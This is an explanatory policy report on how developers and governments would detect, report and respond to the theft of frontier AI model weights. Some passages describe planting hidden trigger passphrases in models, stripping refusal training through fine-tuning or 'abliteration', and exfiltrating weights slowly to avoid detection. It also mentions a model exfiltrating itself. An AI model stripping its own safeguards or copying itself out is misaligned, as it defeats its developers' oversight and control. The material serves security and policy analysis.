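# How Developers and Governments Would Respond to the Theft of a Frontier AI Model

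## What is weight theft, and has a frontier model ever been stolen?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time. Like other neural networks, it consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell only access to the models, which are therefore called "closed". Weight theft is copying a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. Anyone who has a copy can run the model.

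Researchers have written a good deal about how to prevent the theft of a frontier model, but less about how to respond to one. A 2024 study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, supplies much of the vocabulary but leaves planning for the aftermath outside its scope. Yet the response of the company and its government could change the pace of AI development more than the thief's use of the model.

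### What the file holds

When someone types a question to a chatbot, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word fragment that might come next. The weights are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. In training, computers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its guesses with what actually followed, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The finished weights are stored in a file, which is terabytes in size for the largest models.

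Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into finding its weights. RAND's researchers cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old, and Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report from December 2026, puts the investment in today's strongest systems in the billions. A thief avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two more things. The first is computing power to run the model, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, which a competent engineer may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

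Most of the developer's safeguards don't work on a stolen copy. A company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close a customer's account because every request passes through its servers. Someone running a private copy faces none of this. The size of the file helps the defender a little, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a few pages of text.

None of this applies to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so there is no point in guarding particular copies.

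### Weights, methods and answers

Politicians use "model theft" for several different losses. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga, targets firms that query American models in bulk and learn from the replies, which doesn't involve taking the weights. The distinction matters because both the taker and the victim end up with something different in each case.

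*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes stolen weights as immediate, deployable capability, because the thief can run the model and adapt it without doing its own research. But the thief gets only one model, as it was on the day of the theft, and it becomes outdated over time.

Algorithmic secrets are the methods a developer used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and include network designs, training recipes, data-cleaning methods and ways to run models efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, a laboratory whose methods are sixteen months out of date needs four times the computing power for the same result.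 Stealing the current methods would remove that disadvantage, and the gain would carry over to every later model.

A stolen training recipe is of little use to a group without chips, data and skilled engineers. For a group that has them, it can be very useful. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A spy who obtained the technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model his side trained from then on. The team therefore rates some secrets as more strategically valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. Such secrets are also harder to guard, because a key idea may fit into an overheard phone call and many employees know it. Stealing weights can also expose some of these methods, since a thief can work them out by studying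 the weights.

Distillation does not require stealing a model's weights or its training methods. A company trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", often at a much lower cost than training from scratch, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. The company gets an imitation trained on its own computers, and the teacher's weights never leave its developer's servers. American complaints that Chinese companies do this on a large scale became a major dispute in 2026. Even specialists have not settled on terms. RAND's 2024 study covers "mimicry" as well as copying, and lists distillation among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights.

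Criminals also steal the digital keys that companies use to access paid AI services, then run the models at the victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant saw bills of up to $1 million. In one case, a supplier to a black-market reseller made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim can end this kind of theft by cancelling the key, but has no similar way to disable a copied weight file.

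### How well the companies guard the file

RAND's 2024 study grades protection on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint these definitions and base their own scale for algorithmic secrets on them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
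|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but far more access | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
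| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The definitions are more tentative at the higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim can do so. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the upper rows are less certain.

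An SL4-class operation costs $10 million, about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year. The $10 million probably overstates the cost to a state, since its intelligence service has already paid for most of the tools and infrastructure and reuses them.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that the companies do not publish their own security grades. She added that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND's benchmark for SL2 rules out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who gathered their expert evidence in 2025, were somewhat more positive. They thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that their lower levels require, and that an ordinary company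 could reach SL3. They thought a developer might need help from the government to reach SL4 and SL5.

The newest and most specific estimate is from 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3, a stronger claim than Reuters made. According to Newsit, Anthropic conceded that it must invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, and OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection. Neither company disputed the estimate in the replies Newsit reported.

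If the grade is right, the two companies can expect to stop most criminals and have a reasonable chance of stopping a disloyal employee, but they should not expect to stop a routine operation by a top intelligence service.

### The public record

In 2024, RAND researchers counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be taken back. People with legitimate access leaked both models, and neither leak is known to have involved a foreign state.

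The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, kept its programme for researchers going, and in July published the successor, Llama 2, for general download. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024 and performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Both companies were publishing weights as part of their strategy, so their mild responses are poor evidence of how a developer of closed models would respond to the theft of its best one.

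On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for a description of their defences. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, Khanna argued that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity with a stolen model, and that China could erase the American lead in AI with a click. He also wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never before depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. Alper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese firms, but that only a few thefts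 of weights are known.

None of the five companies appears to have answered Khanna in public by early December 2026, and none has announced the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Several incidents short of weight theft have come to light since the spring. In one, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within hours of confirming an outsider's tip. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights.

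The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms hosting AI applications that had break-ins between October and the first days of November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Where the attackers' aim is clear, they wanted customers' passwords and access keys. One victim, Fireworks AI, found no evidence that the intruders had reached models or training data, though several of the other investigations were still open.

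House committees then published a joint report on Chinese AI models in November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners list five findings, one of which is that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities "extracted" from American models. None of the five is about weight theft. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have made public.

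The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has taken a leading model. Companies are graded at about level 3, and RAND's researchers note that the most skilled intruders typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence that no victim has yet had to respond to such a theft in public, so any account of the response has to rely on older espionage cases, exercises and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which China copies the weights of the leading American model.

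### What the victim stands to lose

Khanna's letters refer to a lead. A developer's lead is the time its rival would need to match its current capability. If a Chinese laboratory could match today's best American model in nine months, the lead is nine months. Safety time is the part of the lead that the developer spends testing its next model and making it safe before building or releasing it. An AI race is a competition in which each side hurries because it fears that the other will get there first.

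Suppose the developer with the nine-month lead has set aside three months for safety work. It can afford them and still come out ahead. Now suppose that a theft cuts the lead to two months. The developer can keep its three months and fall behind, or shorten them and stay in front with a model it has tested less. (The numbers are only an illustration. How far a stolen model would really shorten the lead depends on the thief's chips and engineers.)

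A theft can affect an AI race directly, through what the thief does with the model, and indirectly, through how the victim responds on learning of the loss. The response can intensify the race or ease it. The company may speed up to restore its lead. The government may impose a lockdown on private laboratories, with security clearances, closed networks and limits on staff and publication, or it may take over their work. It may also retaliate against the thief with sanctions, prosecutions or attacks of its own. Or the two sides may start to talk, if the theft persuades them that neither can keep a lead for long. Speeding up feeds a race almost by definition, whereas a lockdown might slow the victim's own researchers more than it slows the rival.

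## How would the victim find out, and whom would it have to tell?

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can still run the model and serve its customers. It would learn of the theft only if someone noticed the copying or found the copy.

### How a theft comes to light

The developer's own records hold the most direct evidence. Servers log which accounts opened the weight files, which machines connected to each other and how much data left the network. A quick transfer of terabytes ought to stand out, but an intruder can spread it over months. Moving a two-terabyte file over 122 days takes a connection of about 1.5 megabits per second, less than a household uses to stream a high-definition film. A company that serves millions of customers could easily miss traffic that small, unless it limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

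In the espionage cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 122 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for all intrusions, up from 11 the year before. Spies have reason to stay hidden, unlike criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that sits on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. A developer that did so and found an intruder on day 400 would have no record of the first ten months, and might never learn how the intruder got in or what they copied.

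These figures probably make defenders look better than they are, because they cover only the intrusions that somebody found. If a developer discovers an intrusion four months after it began, the thief may have had the model for up to four months, and the developer may already have a better one.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and outsiders alerted them in the rest. Intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when the warning came from an outsider, compared with nine days when victims detected them on their own. Anthropic also learned from an outsider's tip that contractors were using models outside their assigned work.

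Insiders are harder to spot because they have permission to use the systems they steal from. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, the employee uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and Google discovered the uploads only the following winter.

If a state stole the model, the victim might learn of it from an intelligence agency, for example one that already has access to the foreign laboratory's network and sees the weights arrive. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, urges American agencies to look for operations against AI developers and to share what they find through classified and unclassified channels. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional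 commission that the National Security Agency (NSA) has two centres that could do this. In the same testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he described CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, as short of staff after layoffs.

### Recognising a stolen model

If the thief publishes the weights or sells access to the model, the developer can test whether the model is its own. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests planting a secret passphrase. The developer adds training examples that pair a string no ordinary user would type with an equally odd reply. The model learns to give that reply reliably, and because the response is stored in the weights, any copy will give it too. When a suspicious service appears, the developer can enter the passphrase and check the reply. If the expected reply is a random twelve-digit number, an unrelated model has about one chance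 in a trillion of producing it by chance.

Planting a trigger takes little data. Lohn cites Anthropic research in which 250 documents were enough, although the models were much smaller than today's frontier systems.

A passphrase also helps distinguish weight theft from distillation. The makers of a student model don't know the passphrase, so their training data is very unlikely to include the reply to it. A correct reply is therefore good evidence that somebody copied the weights.

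Developers can also look for a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern that nobody planted. A developer can record the probabilities its model gives to the next word across a fixed list of prompts, or the mistakes it makes on strange inputs, and compare them with the suspect model's. If the thief has published the weights, the developer can compare them directly. A lightly altered copy will usually be far closer to the original than a model trained separately. Similar answers alone are weaker evidence than a passphrase, since distillation or shared training data could also produce them.

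A careful thief can make these tests harder by training the copy further to try to erase a trigger, or by filtering out odd inputs before they reach the model. Lohn thinks the Chinese authorities are well aware that developers can build triggers into a model. He adds that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

The larger problem is that every such test needs access to the suspect model, which a state has good reasons to withhold. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut the developer's prices, because it lacks the hardware and the scale, and that publishing the weights would harm it diplomatically. If a state runs its copy only on a closed network, the developer cannot enter the passphrase. The Cipher Brief's article describes another possibility, in which Chinese developers steal an unreleased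 model and distil it into smaller ones of their own. Outsiders would see only the smaller models, which probably would not respond to the passphrase. The victim might notice that a rival had improved suddenly, but legitimate research or ordinary distillation could explain that just as well.

### Four states of knowledge

A victim's options depend on how much it knows and who else knows it. If nobody discovers the theft, the response effect is zero, and whatever the theft adds to the race comes from the thief's use of the model. In the earlier example, a developer that didn't know its nine-month lead had shrunk to two would still spend three months on safety work, and would fall behind without understanding why. The developer may well react when the rival catches up, but it will attribute the rival's progress to talent or chips.

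The victim would often only suspect a theft. Investigators might find that an intruder had reached the machines next to the weights a year earlier, and that the logs from that time are gone. The company can tighten its security and speed up its next model without proof, but the government would struggle to justify sanctions or a prosecution. It is also difficult to show that nothing left the network, so a company could speed up its work in response to a theft that never happened.

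A victim may also be certain of a theft but keep it secret. OpenAI handled a smaller breach this way. In 2023, an intruder got into its internal messaging system and saw details of how its technology worked. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They had judged the intruder to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later.

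Governments have another reason to keep quiet. Suppose an American agency sees stolen weights on a Chinese server because it has a spy there or has hacked the network. If officials announce the theft, the Chinese side will look for the source. Prosecutors also cannot use the evidence in court without exposing the source. American officials faced the same problem with the decoded Soviet cables that identified atomic spies. The agency may even hesitate to tell the company that built the model, because most of its staff have no security clearance.

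If officials keep their knowledge of the theft secret, they are limited to responses they can carry out quietly or explain in some other way. The government can impose a lockdown and cite general concern about espionage, attack the thief's computers covertly, or encourage the company to move faster. It could also raise the matter privately with the thief's government, at some risk to its intelligence source. Otherwise, the thief doesn't know the theft has been discovered, so the theft cannot become a reason for the two sides to talk. Secrecy therefore seems to favour the responses most likely to intensify a race.

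Once a theft is public, governments can use sanctions, indictments and open negotiation. Politicians also come under pressure to act, whether or not they have a good option. The public may still not know who was behind the theft. Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and with what confidence, and a copy of the model on a file-sharing site proves that it leaked without showing who leaked it.

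### Reporting duties

The law can make a theft public, or at least bring it to a regulator's attention. Four sets of rules apply to the leading American developers, and they differ most in how they treat a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is a theft reportable before it causes harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, State of California | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
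| RAISE Act, New York State Legislature | The same | 72 hours from establishing the incident, or from having grounds for a reasonable belief in it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days from learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed |
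| US securities rule of 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days from the company's decision that it is material | The public | Yes, if it is material |

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its second trigger that could apply to a stolen model is harm from a "catastrophic risk". That means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does something such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. This trigger also requires the harm to have happened already. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. So if a foreign state copied a laboratory's best model and used it quietly, the laboratory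 would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft.

New York's original law was stricter. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers would have had to report "unauthorized disclosure of the model's weights" if it raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same injury requirement as California's law and doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. These fines are very small for companies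 that spend billions on a model.

Both states exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws, though state officials may pass the reports on to the federal government. Lohn told the commission that the two states' reporting laws make only "generic demands for incident reporting". He suggested that CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, as the Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity directives to pipeline and rail operators.

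The European rule comes closest to a duty to report the theft itself. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Unauthorised access would therefore count even if the intruder did not copy the weights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved in the breach is enough to require a report. The first report must cover the dates, the chain of events, the model, any harm, what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

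The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists harms such as death and damage to critical infrastructure but not theft, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company's lawyers could therefore claim that it has no duty to report a harmless theft, though they would have to explain why the code names exfiltration and sets a deadline for reporting it.

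An American signatory that learned of a theft from a classified briefing might have to tell the EU within five days while US law forbade it to say anything. Signatories can redact their safety reports on each model to comply with their own country's national security laws, but the corresponding clause for incident reports mentions only EU law. The deadlines do allow for "exceptional circumstances", which a company in this position would presumably invoke.

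American securities law requires disclosure to protect investors, not outsiders whom the theft might harm. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It could argue that a theft is not material because it still has its weights and customers, but few investors would regard the theft of its best model as unimportant. If the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can delay disclosure for 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances 60 more. A government trying to protect a secret source could therefore have about four months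 before the company must disclose the theft.

This duty has applied to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the start. It now also applies to SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI and went public in June 2026, and to Anthropic, which followed in November with a record $81.3 billion share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A theft at SpaceX or Anthropic would be much harder to keep quiet than it would have been a year earlier.

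None of the four rules would require a developer to notify an American intelligence agency of a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. The EU's AI Office might learn of it before the White House. Companies can tell the government voluntarily, and in *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that many already have channels for doing so. He also asked for clearer rules on whether information that companies volunteer could later become public. A company unsure whether its report could become public might well wait for legal advice before telling anyone.

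### The first days after discovery

The developer's first job is to close the route the thief used, which won't recover the stolen copy but can stop any copying still under way. This can be difficult. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives standard clean-ups and restarts, and that the equipment it infects keeps few traces for investigators. The developer may have to replace devices and change every password and key without being sure that it has found everything.

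The developer should also warn the people whom the thief could now attack. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer may have a fairly exact list of those flaws. Lohn says that American AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. A thief with the same model could find many of them again, and may have taken the list as well. But the people who maintain the software already receive more reports than they can handle, and when they publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not yet updated. Meserole expects small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be the most exposed, and they are also the least able to respond quickly.

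Other laboratories need a warning too, since the same intruder may be in their networks. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), have agreed to share information about threats. SpaceXAI is not a member. Meserole, who runs the forum, said companies also need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to tell each other.

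The developer then has to decide whether to keep selling access to the model. Withdrawing it would not affect the stolen copy, and customers who use the model to find and repair flaws would lose it. Withdrawal could still improve security, because the thief can search the stolen copy for inputs that mislead the model or defeat its safeguards, with unlimited attempts and a full view of the weights. Those inputs should also work on the public version, because it is the same model. Customers who let it read their email or operate their software would be at risk until the developer retrained or replaced it. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to decide whether to launch it early. Banerjee assumes that if a thief offered such a model to the public, the developer would release its best model and win on price. The theft would then have shortened the time for testing.

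Developers have made few public commitments about this period, and the law requires little of them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A theft without injuries isn't a critical safety incident, so a company can satisfy the law without saying what it would do after such a theft. The law lets it leave out details to protect its security. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because California requires them to follow the framework they publish.

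Besides reporting a theft, companies that signed the EU code have committed to update their safety report on a model if an event seriously undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. The theft of a model with dangerous abilities could well do so, because the case may rest on safeguards that don't work on a stolen copy. The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update and sets no fixed deadline.

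## What could the thief do with the stolen model?

A stolen model helps the thief only to the extent that it is better than the best model the thief could otherwise run, and only until the thief's other options catch up. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which are free to download, were only a few months behind the leading closed ones.

### Selling it

The thief could sell access to the model, as the developer does. Banerjee argues, using Russia as the example, that a thief could not undercut the developer. That argument is weaker for China, whose companies already compete on price. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven sets of test tasks. Chinese companies would also welcome more customers. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI,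 puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But selling access would also let the developer test the stolen model for a planted passphrase, and the extra revenue would have to justify that risk.

The thief could also sell the file to a foreign government. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, ten times RAND's figure for the cost of a standard state operation to steal it. He is unsure that many would, since open-weight models are nearly as good and the buyer would learn little about how to build the next model. He expects interest only from countries that are themselves racing to build human-level AI. Each buyer could also reveal the theft.

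### Running it without safeguards

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. The stolen copy keeps that training because it is part of the weights, but the thief can remove it. The usual way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another is "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. Banerjee expects thieves to use the resulting "helpful-only" model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development.

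The best evidence of what a thief would gain comes from hacking tests. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against the leading American models. They switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, so the American models ran as they would for a thief. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software into working attacks. The American models ran code of their choosing on the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

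A Chinese agency that had stolen one of those American models in July would have closed this gap as soon as it got the copy running. It could also have afforded many failed attempts. UK AISI paid about $85 at list prices for one long attempt on the simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. But the test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores probably overstate what these models could do against a well-run company. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, so China already had a model that could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network after someone had let it in.

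### How many copies the thief could run

A thief needs chips to run the model. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them just to hold its weights. A criminal group could rent that many. Running the model on a large scale takes many more chips, which gives the United States a big advantage over China.

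Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent, and Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, along with chips from several smaller Chinese chipmakers, and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 1.8 to 4.8 million) out of about 20 million worldwide.

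| Source of China's chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million, working instead from the computing power that China's chatbots, businesses and training runs need. The agreement is limited evidence that the figure is right, because the second estimate depends on a guess that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any moment. If the true share is 10 per cent, the total rises to 5.6 million, and if it is 30 per cent, the total falls to 1.9 million.

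A state that wanted to keep a theft secret would probably not put the weights on rented servers in Malaysia, where the servers' owner might notice them. Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them already in use or reserved. On these estimates, the five American companies have five to fourteen times as much computing power as China.

Suppose, then, that the developer has a million H100-equivalents for running its model and the thief has a tenth as many. ChinaTalk's second article assumes that one H100-equivalent can process about 800,000 tokens an hour, and that chips set aside for running models are busy 55 per cent of the time. The thief's 100,000 chips could then process 44 billion tokens an hour. A copy running nonstop at 50 tokens a second processes 180,000 tokens an hour, so the thief could run about 244,000 copies at once, against the developer's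 2.4 million. The largest models probably need more computing per token than ChinaTalk's average. If they need ten times as much, the thief could still run about 24,000 copies.

24,000 copies would be plenty for hacking, since RAND's definition of a top-priority state operation involves 1,000 specialists. Having only a tenth of the chips would limit the thief much more if it wanted to serve hundreds of millions of customers or keep up with the developer's research.

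The count in H100-equivalents also understates how well China could run a stolen model. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States banned their sale in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models. Training needs the best chips, which China is short of, so stolen weights would give it a model that it would struggle to train itself but could run well on the chips it has.

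This advantage may not last, because the supply of new chips favours the United States even more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which had not gone through when ChinaTalk made its count, would increase China's supply.

### Training other models on it

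A thief with its own laboratory could use the stolen model to improve the models it builds. It could adapt the copy directly, or train its own models on the copy's outputs, a method called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways Chinese developers use American models for training. They ask the models for practice problems and answers, extract their step-by-step reasoning, have them clean up training data, and use them to grade the work of the model being trained.

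All four would be easier with the weights. American developers hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, but a thief could read all of it. The thief would also see the probability of every possible next word, which is more informative than the one word a customer receives. And it would not have to keep opening new accounts to replace those the developer closed.

Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At ChinaTalk's rate, a thief with 10,000 H100-equivalents could generate 400 billion tokens in about 50 hours, or in three weeks if the model needed ten times the usual computing. The thief would have to use its own scarce chips, whereas companies that distil through customer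 accounts use the developer's. This is a small disadvantage, since the chips would be busy for only days or weeks.

It is harder to say how much better the thief's models would become. CNAS concedes that nobody can properly measure the effect of distillation without training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese companies already distil released American models, so stealing one would help them less than the ease of distillation suggests. Stealing an unreleased model would help much more, because they can't distil it through customer access.

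Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about the developer's methods from the weights alone, beyond the architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them. A reader who replied to his article doubted that anyone could extract such secrets that way. RAND's researchers expect a thief to learn more from the weights. The disagreement may not matter much because, as Banerjee points out, an intruder who can copy the weights has probably copied many of the secrets too.

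### How many months a theft would gain

Several groups measured in 2026 how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones. They calculate the time lag by finding the earlier American model that performed about as well.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models against best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
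| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The last CAISI row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The developers report better results for their own models. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI used some non-public tests, and the model did worse on several of them.

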